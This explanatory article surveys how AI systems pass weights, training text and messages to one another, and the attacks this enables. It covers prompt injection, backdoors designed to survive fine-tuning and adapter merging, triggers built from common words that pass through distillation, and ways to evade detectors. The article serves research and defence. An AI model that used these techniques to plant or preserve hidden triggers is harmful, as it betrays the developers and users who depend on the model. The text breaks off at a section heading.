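# Communication and knowledge transfer between AI systems, and the security risks they create

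## The ways one AI system passes something to another

Knowledge transfer between AI systems happens when one model uses something that another model has learned or produced. There are four ways to do this. A developer can start a new model from the trained numbers, or weights, of an old one, or train a model on text that another model wrote. Two running models can also send each other text or, more rarely, one can pass its internal state directly to the other. These are ordinary engineering methods that save computing power and let programs from different companies divide a job. They also create a security problem, because they can transfer a hidden fault in one model, or an instruction that an outsider slipped into a message, along with the useful material.

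### The parts of a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the training text more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed regardless of what a user types.

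Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA replaces a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while with $r = 8$ the two added matrices have 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. The training produces a small file that anyone with the same base model can attach to it.

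A running model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The operator, who deploys the model, usually begins the window with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user may never see. Then come the user's messages, the model's replies, and any documents or search results that the surrounding software adds. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the parts, and the model is trained to treat them differently, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat a search result only as information and not as instructions. Many of the attacks in later sections depend on this.

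An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, often over many steps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of planning a trip. A chatbot can only write out the best plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context window for the next step.

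Because the context window starts afresh with each session, many agents keep memory files, which are plain-text notes that an agent writes in one session and the software loads in another. Several agents can share the same file. Software projects use a similar file, AGENTS.md, to give expectations and working instructions to any agent that works on them. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists AGENTS.md among the open standards looked after by the foundation, which is itself part of the Linux Foundation.

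### The four channels compared

| Channel | Does the receiver change for good? | Can a person read what passes? | Who controls the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused weights | Yes, it starts out as a copy | No | Whoever published the model |
| Outputs used as training data | Yes, through training | The text, yes; what it will teach, not reliably | Whoever runs the teacher or compiled the dataset |
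| Text messages | No, unless someone saves the text and loads or trains on it later | Yes, if anyone looks | Anyone who can write where the agent reads |
| Internal states | Usually not | No | Usually the operator who also runs the receiver |

Whether the change lasts determines how it can be undone. An operator can end a session that has gone wrong, but a model with a fault in its weights needs to be retrained or replaced, and so may every model built on it. Memory files are an intermediate case. If an agent reads a bad note each morning, its behaviour changes for as long as the file is there, even though its weights stay the same. Text can also move from one row of the table to another. For example, messages become training data when a developer collects the conversations of running agents and trains the next model on them.

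Human review is a limited safeguard against what AI systems pass to one another. Agents can produce more text than anyone will read. Training data can also carry a trait that a careful reader would miss. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs that have no meaningful connection with that trait. Internal states, such as the KV cache (the stored results of processing the text a model has read so far), are arrays of numbers with no plain-language version to inspect.

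Weights are easier to control than messages in one respect, because a downloaded model is a fixed file. The developer can test it for weeks, and the publisher can't alter that copy in the meantime. A message reaches an agent while it is working, and the sender may have adapted it to that agent. The advantage of a fixed file depends on how good the tests are. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, point out that developers who take an open model from a third party, or who get another model's supervision over the internet, often have trouble verifying that the model or supervision contains no hidden conditional behaviour.

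Kong and colleagues instead sort agent communication by whether an agent is communicating with a user, another agent, or its environment of tools and data. This division suits a survey of protocols and helps in deciding whom to trust. But all three classes fall mainly in the row for text messages, and a model can pick up a fault from another model without exchanging messages with it.

### Transfer learning and distillation

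Two of the channels, transfer learning and distillation, work through training, and people often confuse them. Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task or dataset as the starting point for another. With language models, this nearly always means fine-tuning the existing weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't require copying the teacher's weights, and the student can be smaller or have a different design.

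A model can get its starting weights from one model and be trained further on text from another. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose developers distilled its reasoning into smaller Qwen and Llama models. The smaller models started with weights from Alibaba and Meta and were then trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Tracing the behaviour of such a model therefore involves examining both the model that supplied its weights and the one that generated its training text.

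To see what a student can learn from a teacher, it helps to look at how the probabilities arise. The model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each token $i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A higher one flattens the distribution and gives the unlikely tokens a larger share.

For example, a model continuing "Swallow the tablet with some" might have only three possible next tokens: "water" with a logit of 4, "food" with 2 and "wine" with 0. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1 (they sum to slightly over 1 because of rounding), and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 2. A student that gets only the chosen token, most likely "water", learns that "water" fits, while one that gets the probabilities also learns that "food" is a reasonable alternative and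 "wine" a poor one. It also learns the exact gaps between the logits, since $\log(p_i/p_j) = (z_i - z_j)/T$.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed in 2015 that students benefit from these softened probabilities. In its usual form the distillation loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

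Here $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, with the temperature in brackets, and $y$ is the token that comes next in the training text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's weight relative to the text. The factor $T^2$ keeps the teacher's contribution from becoming too small at high temperatures. The slope of the KL term with respect to a student's logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, and at high temperatures the difference $q_i - p_i$ itself shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

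A student might have "food" and "wine" the wrong way round, with logits of 4, 0 and 2. If the next token in the text is "water", the second term of the loss is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher. The KL term is higher because of the error, at 0.20 for temperature 1 and 0.62 for temperature 2, including the factor of 4. So the probabilities can correct a student on tokens that never appear in the text. For the same reason, they can carry information that nobody would find by reading that text.

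### Sequence, logit and on-policy distillation

In sequence distillation the student gets only the text the teacher wrote. Training is then ordinary fine-tuning, with the loss

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the teacher's answer. It needs no more access than an ordinary customer of the teacher has. DeepSeek-R1's small offspring came about this way. Text that the teacher samples from its own probabilities does contain the same information as the probabilities, but thinly spread: with the logits above, "wine" would turn up about once in 63 draws, and a long text hardly ever returns to exactly the same point for a second draw.

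Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token at every position of a fixed text, with the KL term above as the loss. The developer needs either the teacher's weights or an interface that returns probabilities, and the two models must usually share a token vocabulary. Google trained its 2025 Gemma 3 models with a version that uses only a sample of the teacher's probabilities at each position.

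Both methods have a weakness. The student practises on text that someone else wrote, and once it is in use it has to continue its own. A slip early in an answer can take it to a place that its training never covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the text while the teacher supplies probabilities at each step of it. Fu and colleagues give the loss as

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim q}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

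Here $y \sim q$ means that the student generates the answer, and dividing by $|y|$, the answer's length, averages over its tokens. The student now comes first in the KL divergence, which is called reverse KL. The usual forward KL mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Other implementations use other divergences, as Fu and colleagues note; the method's defining feature is that it uses the student's own text. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models, also from 2025, went through an on-policy stage.

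On-policy distillation differs from sequence distillation in three ways: the student gets the teacher's probabilities, the KL divergence is reversed, and the student generates the training text. If a fault spreads more easily under one method than the other, any of these differences could explain it. Fu and colleagues therefore include logit distillation on fixed teacher text and a hybrid that applies reverse KL to fixed teacher text, so that neighbouring methods differ in only one way.

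### What the two protocols carry

Text messages between running systems increasingly follow one of two open standards. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024. It connects a model to data sources such as files and databases, tools such as search engines and calculators, and workflows such as specialised prompts (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To call a tool, the client software sends a server a short structured message that names the tool, supplies its arguments (for a search tool, the query) and identifies the program making the call. The server returns a result, which the client can add to the model's context window. If the tool needs something more partway through, such as the user's confirmation, the server requests it and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

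The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the main change as the removal of protocol-level sessions, which makes each request self-contained. A server that has to keep track of a job can issue a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) presents early work on an extension in which the server receives a label with a file's details while the file itself goes directly to storage.

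Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools, and A2A the horizontal layer, which connects peer agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a public file that lists an agent's identity, capabilities, address and login method. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data. An artifact is a task's output.

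Suppose a planning agent needs a driving route from another company's agent. Its software fetches the other agent's card from a standard location and sends a message with the request. The other agent opens a task and reports its status as submitted, working, perhaps waiting for more input, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The route comes back as an artifact. For a simple request, the other agent may reply without opening a task. It may well use MCP to consult a map service, but the planning agent isn't shown this. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, Ghumare explains, and hides its model, tools, memory and internal plan. A company can therefore sell an agent's services without exposing how it works. The customer has to judge the agent by the card its owner wrote and the results it delivers.

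Both standards now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. According to ITWeb's *Why your business should care about AI agents*, Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and joined in August. MCP is in heavy use. ITWeb reports 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits by February 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure above 400 million by July, and Model Context Protocol's own post puts it close to half a billion. Many of these downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same package repeatedly, so the counts show growth better than they show the number of users.

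A2A's adoption is harder to judge. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. Support can mean anything from a listed logo to a working product, and both bodies have an interest in the standard's success. There are concrete deployments. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its phones' operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. However, TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* describes a consultancy, Emerton Data, that relies heavily on MCP but does not yet make much use of A2A, because its clients are still building agents for single tasks. One firm proves little, but its experience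 fits the figures in suggesting that agents commonly call tools, while delegating work to other organisations' agents is at an earlier stage.

### Terms for the attacks

Prompt injection is text in the material a model processes that gets the model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The material might be a web page, an email, a tool's result or another agent's message. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Users typically write jailbreaks to get around the developer's rules, while prompt injection typically comes from an outsider and works against the user.

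A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues, for example, trained models to reply with a fixed refusal sentence when the prompt contained a chosen trigger and to answer normally otherwise. Someone who tests such a model without knowing the trigger will probably see nothing unusual.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. For backdoors, it needs to be read alongside the false trigger rate, which is how often the same behaviour occurs without the trigger. If the intended behaviour is refusal, a model that refuses everything would have a success rate of 100% without having a backdoor. Fu and colleagues therefore subtract the false trigger rate from the success rate. The success rate also depends on what counts as the intended behaviour. Mansurov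 and colleagues use another language model to judge whether each reply amounts to a refusal, and they separately report how often the reply matches the planted sentence exactly. A refusal in different words counts under the first measure but not the second, so success rates from two experiments are comparable only if both counted the same thing.

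## Building on another model's weights

A developer who starts from a published model gets useful features without paying for the training that produced them. The developer also inherits the original's weaknesses, which an attacker can study in the public copy, and any backdoor planted before publication. How much of this survives depends largely on which weights the developer retrains and whether an attacker prepared for the retraining.

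### Feature reuse and full fine-tuning

A neural network computes in layers, each using the outputs of earlier ones. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers respond to larger shapes, and the last layer uses these responses to choose a label. A pattern that a layer responds to is called a feature. The classifier can be written as $h(g(x))$, where $x$ is the picture, $g$ is the layers that compute its features, and $h$ is the last layer or layers, which choose the label.

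With feature reuse, the developer copies $g$, freezes it so that training doesn't change its weights, and trains a new $h$. With full fine-tuning, the developer starts from the copied weights and trains all of them.

Reusing another model's features greatly reduces the data developers need. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, built a system to recognise 65 people's faces on top of VGG-Face, a public model trained on 2.6 million pictures of other people. With ten pictures per person, it reached 93% accuracy, while the same network starting from random weights did little better than guessing. With 90 pictures per person, retraining only the last layer gave 98.6% accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 75.9%. Full fine-tuning did better at recognising flowers, starting from a model trained on general photographs, with 95.6% accuracy against 43.6% for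 retraining only the last layer. So developers have good reasons, usually unrelated to security, for choosing either method.

Suppose that $g$ contains a neuron, a single unit of a layer, that is active only when a picture shows a yellow sticker. Retraining $h$ can't remove the neuron, because $g$ is frozen. It also barely changes the connections from the neuron into $h$. The gradient for the weight between neuron $j$ and output $k$ is $a_j\delta_k$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activity and $\delta_k$ is the error at the output. On clean pictures $a_j$ is zero, so the weight keeps its initial value unless the developer uses a penalty that shrinks all weights. When a sticker appears, the neuron disturbs the outputs, which tests on clean pictures can't reveal.

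Full fine-tuning can change $g$ too. But clean examples still create no direct pressure to change a neuron that is inactive on all of them. Whether the neuron survives depends on how much the weights around it change.

### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this on traffic signs. They planted backdoors in a classifier of American signs by adding training pictures with a small sticker on the sign and a false label. One version classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the classifier labelled their photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

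The transfer test used a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs, with its feature layers frozen and its last three layers retrained from scratch on clean Swedish signs.

| Swedish classifier derived from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

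The backdoored model would have passed any ordinary check, since it was more accurate on clean signs than the model without a backdoor. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the backdoor-free model. Gu and colleagues' headline figure, a 25% drop, matches only the amplified version. That version was 25.1 points less accurate than the backdoor-free model on signs with the trigger, and 4.4 points less accurate on clean signs.

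Some groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons fired in the Swedish model. But without amplification, the Swedish model still labeled most signs with the trigger correctly. The attacker also could not choose which wrong label a sign got. The gradient argument above suggests that the backdoor was limited because the new last layers had never learned how to respond to those neurons.

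### Weaknesses shared with the public original

An attacker can also exploit reused weights without planting anything. Wang and colleagues based their attack on the fact that $h$ receives only the output of $g$. If the attacker alters a picture $x$ into $x'$ so that $g(x') = g(t)$, where $t$ is a picture of another person, then $h(g(x')) = h(g(t))$ whatever the developer trained $h$ to do. The attacker needs only the public model to compute $g$. In practice the match is approximate, because the attacker must keep the change to the picture too small to notice.

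When every layer but the last was frozen, the classifiers gave altered pictures the attacker's chosen wrong label in 92.6% of attempts on faces and 95.9% on irises. The rate was 43.7% for a traffic-sign classifier with 10 of its 16 layers frozen, and 1.1% for a flower classifier with none frozen. The task and the permitted change to the picture also varied, and the flower classifier had a different architecture, so these figures aren't a clean comparison of training methods. Better evidence comes from the traffic-sign task alone, where the attack worked best when it targeted layer 10, the last frozen one, and worse when it targeted earlier or later layers.

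When conventional attacks targeted the public model's own labels, under 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled the derived models. The derived models share the public model's features but draw their own boundaries between labels. Keeping the choice of public model secret is weak protection. Wang and colleagues used specially made test pictures to match all seven derived models they tried to the right public model, though this worked only where the developer had retrained just the last layer.

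Later attacks needed even less knowledge. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the feature layers, without the list of labels. It lowered the accuracy of a standard image classifier by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* likewise assumes that the attacker has only the public model.

Wang and colleagues tested their attack only on image classifiers. A language model with a LoRA adapter falls between their frozen and fully fine-tuned cases. The adapter changes the computation in every layer it attaches to, so the features of the original and the descendant no longer match exactly.

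### Backdoors designed to be inherited

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for the attacker to regain control over the label. Its latent backdoor ties the trigger to the features of a target, such as a particular person's face, for which the published model has no label. A picture with the trigger produces nearly the same features as a picture of the target, in a layer that the attacker expects customers to freeze. The published model's outputs don't reveal the backdoor. If a customer later adds the target as a label and trains the last layer on untampered photographs, that training connects the features to the label and completes the backdoor.

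With at most 50 pictures of the target, the attack success rate was 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single picture, average rates were between 47% and 92%. Yao and colleagues describe the derived models' accuracy as comparable to normal, but the face recogniser's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, which a careful customer might notice. They also tried targeting several politicians at once, in case one of them later became president and was added to the White House's recognition system. With nine targets, the success rate was still 60%.

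The attack's success rate fell to 0% when the customer retrained any layer before the one that carried the trigger. But customers often have too little data to fine-tune the whole model. In Wang and colleagues' face task, with 50 pictures per person, retraining the last three of the 16 layers gave 19.1% accuracy, against 97.7% for retraining only the last layer.

Full fine-tuning was already normal for language models, and Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that a backdoor could survive it. They worked with BERT, a Google language model that developers fine-tuned for jobs such as classifying reviews. Let $L_P$ be the loss on examples with the trigger, which is low when the backdoor works, and $L_{FT}$ the user's own loss. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by about

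$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, $L_P$ rises and the user's training weakens the backdoor, but if they point the same way, the training strengthens it. Kurita and colleagues prepared the weights so that the gradients would not point in opposite directions, and used rare words as triggers. These words seldom occur in the user's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes the numbers that represent them.

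One attack was developed on film reviews from IMDb, and the model was then fine-tuned on a different set of reviews, as a user would do. With ordinary poisoning, the model labelled only 14.5% of negative reviews as positive when the trigger was present. With the specially prepared weights, it mislabelled all of them, while its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.2%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The special preparation wasn't always necessary, since ordinary poisoning also reached 100% when the attack was developed on Yelp or Amazon reviews instead. Company names worked as triggers too, which suggests that a firm might profit from a model that rates text more positively when it contains the firm's name. Spam filters were harder to attack. The best attack that kept normal accuracy let through 57.8% of spam messages, probably because spam has so many other recognizable features.

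### Does further fine-tuning clean a model?

Kurita and colleagues' own results give the claim some support. When they raised the user's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the attack's success rate on reviews dropped from 100% to 65%. A higher learning rate moves the weights further from where the attacker left them, but it also reduces accuracy somewhat.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in newer models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They simulated a user who fine-tunes a model first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targets, then on unrelated tasks. Existing backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while P-Trojan, which they designed to persist, kept over 99%.

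P-Trojan is similar to Kurita and colleagues' method, except that the attacker searches for a trigger whose gradient already agrees with the clean task's. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In a test on film reviews, an ordinary trigger with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% success to 70% after clean fine-tuning, while an optimised one with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. This is what the formula above predicts, though two triggers are too few to establish a general rule.

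Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much fine-tuning can weaken such a backdoor. The limit holds only if the model stays as good at the clean task as before, and it includes a term that grows with the square of the total change in the weights. If the weights change enough, the limit becomes too loose to guarantee that the backdoor survives. Users rarely want a change that large, because it also destroys the abilities they downloaded the model for. Cui and colleagues say that methods for preventing forgetting, such as mixing old training data back in, also protect the backdoor.

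Some attacks even rely on the user's fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists one in which the attacker optimises the weights before release so that the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning would miss it. The survey also lists poisoned weights that make the fine-tuned model leak which records were in the user's training data.

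Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model. It often weakens a backdoor whose maker didn't plan for it, but a weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If the success rate falls from 100% to 30%, an attacker who can make five independent attempts still has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Adapters and merging

LoRA adapters make it easy to pass on altered weights, because the files are small and attach to a base model the user already trusts. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of community-made adapters on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Many users deploy them after a quick check at most. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter.

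An attacker can make a poisoned version of a popular adapter without its training data. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which attackers merged a clean adapter with a poisoned one. The merged adapter has both the skill that attracts users and the backdoor.

The arithmetic shows why merging isn't a cleaning method either. Adding two adapters to a weight matrix $W$ gives

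$$W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

If two adapters are added together and the second is poisoned, its whole contribution remains. The clean adapter may interfere with it on inputs that contain the trigger, but nobody trained it to. Averaging the adapters halves each one's contribution, and averaging all the weights of two models that share a base likewise halves each model's changes to that base. Even at half strength, a strong backdoor may still make the planted answer the most probable one. Because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, only testing the merged model on inputs that contain the trigger can show whether the backdoor still works.

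### Checking a downloaded model

The simplest check is whether the file is the one its publisher posted. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models, with 39 available. They found 22 entries without a checksum, the short code that shows whether a file has changed. One popular model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and nobody mentioned this in the 24 comments below it. They suspected an innocent update and weren't looking for backdoors, but they established that someone could have swapped a model without anyone noticing. Signing and lineage records help against such a swap, but not against a publisher who planted the backdoor.

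Finding a backdoor in a genuine file is harder. Neural Cleanse, an early detector for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that pushes every picture towards one label, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a trigger. Yao and colleagues ran it on a model that had inherited a latent backdoor, and the trigger it reconstructed looked quite different from the real one. Neural Cleanse couldn't be used on the published model at all, because that model didn't yet have the target's label. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least and then retrains the rest. The backdoor began to weaken only after a quarter of the neurons had been removed, and by the end accuracy on clean pictures was below 11.5%.

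To check text classifiers for triggers, Kurita and colleagues inserted every word of the vocabulary into sample texts and counted how often each one changed the label. Rare words that changed it nearly every time stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity models, but less so in the spam model. They acknowledge that a trigger made of several words could escape this check. A trigger can also be the length of the input rather than any words in it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave once the input reached a certain length, and as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough. An ordinary conversation can reach that length without anyone intending it, and a tester who tries only short prompts will never see the misbehavior.

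Scanning the weights avoids having to guess the trigger. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that needs only the adapter file. It classifies the adapter as benign or poisoned based on the changes the adapter makes to four matrices in one layer's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. A repository could scan every upload this way without running the models. However, the evaluation generally assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. Detection rates are likely to be lower once the scan is public, because an attacker can run it on a poisoned adapter and keep adjusting the adapter until it passes.

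## Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

A developer who doesn't trust a downloaded model can use it only as a teacher. The student then starts from weights the developer does trust, and a backdoor in the teacher can reach it only through the teacher's supervision. Whether it does depends largely on how often the trigger, or part of it, appears in the training prompts. It also depends on whether the student gets only the teacher's text or its probabilities as well.

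### Why rare triggers seldom pass

Distillation compares the two models only on the prompts the developer chose. If a share $\rho$ of these prompts contains the trigger, the total loss is

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

where the two terms are the average losses on prompts without and with the trigger. When $\rho$ is zero, the second term disappears. A student that matches the teacher on clean prompts then has nothing more to learn, whatever it would do on seeing the trigger. And because a well-made backdoor hardly changes the teacher's answers to clean prompts, the teacher's text contains no example of the planted behaviour to copy.

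De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this with six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2, which answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. They trained a clean Llama 2 student from each, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a popular public instruction dataset. With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers in 10% to 93% of attempts, and the students in less than 6%. Five of the six teachers had rates below 37%, so some had little harmful behavior to pass on. But the sixth teacher had a rate of 93.3% and its student only 2.0%, which is hard to explain except by the trigger's absence from the training prompts.

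### Triggers made of ordinary words

De Muri and colleagues then showed that a different kind of trigger can survive, one made of several words that are each common in everyday instructions but rarely occur together. The teacher misbehaves reliably only when all of them are present, so its answers during distillation look normal. But each word alone still shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour. Logit distillation copies these small shifts over thousands of prompts, and the student learns to respond to the full combination.

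To check this explanation, they removed from Alpaca every prompt containing any of the words, then put the prompts back in stages. The backdoor passed more strongly as they put more of them back. Most of the effect came from prompts with just one of the words, probably because these are by far the most common.

Distillation sometimes damages a student's safety training in general, so a success rate means little without the false trigger rate. Fu and colleagues call the difference between the two the conditional gap:

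$$G = \Pr(b \mid x^{\text{trig}}) - \Pr(b \mid x^{\text{clean}})$$

Here $b$ is the planted behaviour, $x^{\text{trig}}$ is a request with the trigger and $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the same request without it.

In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, one Llama 3 student gave harmful answers to 59.9% of requests with the trigger and 6.4% of those without it, a gap of 53.5 points. A Qwen student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger, but also to 45.3% of those without it, a gap of only 18 points. When they distilled Llama 2 into a model from the French company Mistral, the student became less safe but had no backdoor, with rates of 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it. A harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French transferred much better, with gaps of 48 to 65 points in the same three pairs of model families.

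The attacker has to guess only roughly which prompts the developer will use, because common English words appear in most datasets. However, triggers chosen for mathematics prompts passed on the switch to French poorly when the prompts covered other subjects. The attack's success also depends on the developer's training settings. In one test, raising the student's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased the attack's success rate from 23.9% to 59.6%, while the student's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 60% to 51%.

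### Benchmark knowledge and refusals through four channels

Mansurov and colleagues compared how teachers pass on backdoors with how they pass on knowledge of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They fine-tuned some Qwen and Gemma teachers on benchmark questions and others to refuse when a trigger was present. They then distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one. Students trained on either 3,000 number sequences written by the teacher or its answers to 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. With each kind of material, the student got either the text or the teacher's probabilities.

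The benchmarks were GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge, which has school-level ones. The table gives averages over the four students. The last column is for a trigger made of common words, the most successful of the four triggers tested.

| Training | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% |
| Number sequences, text only | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% |
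| Number sequences, probabilities | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% |
| Dolly answers, text only | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% |
| Dolly answers, probabilities | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% |

Benchmark scores rose on average through all four channels, including number sequences that contain no science. The refusal backdoor hardly passed through text. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities on Dolly, the backdoor reached 85.5% in the larger Gemma student, 69.0% in the larger Qwen student, and 56.5% and 19.0% in the smaller ones.

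The average GPQA gain of 3.17 points from the text of number sequences is weak evidence of improved scientific ability. The test has 198 four-option questions, so the gain is about six questions, from a starting score close to guessing. A single score on such a test has a sampling error of about three points. The teacher had also trained on these questions, so any real gain comes from leaked test material.

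A control experiment weakens the GPQA result further. Mansurov and colleagues distilled the smaller Qwen student from a clean teacher that had never trained on the benchmark. The student's GPQA score rose by 2.02 points with the clean teacher's number sequences and by 3.54 points with the benchmark-trained teacher's, a difference of three questions. With Dolly text, the clean teacher produced no gain and the benchmark-trained teacher produced a gain of 5.05 points.

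ARC-Challenge gives better evidence because its test set is several times larger and the teacher had trained on separate questions. The same student scored 56.3% after training on the benchmark-trained teacher's number sequences and 47.4% after training on the clean teacher's. Some of this difference may come from practice with the format, since the benchmark-trained teacher had learned only to give the letter of the right answer. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge, but their teacher probably had little new to pass on, since its own score fell from 89.4% to 88.6% after fine-tuning.

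Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how widely each property affects the teacher's output. Benchmark training changes the probabilities in many places, so a student can pick up the change from almost any text, whereas a backdoor changes them mainly where the trigger is present. This explanation fits their results, but a separate experiment, covered in the next section, did pass backdoors through unrelated number sequences.

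The 85.5% figure counts only refusals in other words, because no student ever produced the planted sentence word for word. Rare triggers also worked, at up to 46% in the larger Gemma student, which doesn't fit the rule that rare triggers get lost. One possible reason is that chat models can already refuse and may do so when a prompt looks odd. Refusals from several Qwen students cited the trigger as the reason, for instance because it was not valid database syntax. The base models did answer the same prompts, so distillation had changed something. But Mansurov and colleagues didn't try other odd words in place of the trigger, and they ran most settings only once.

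### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

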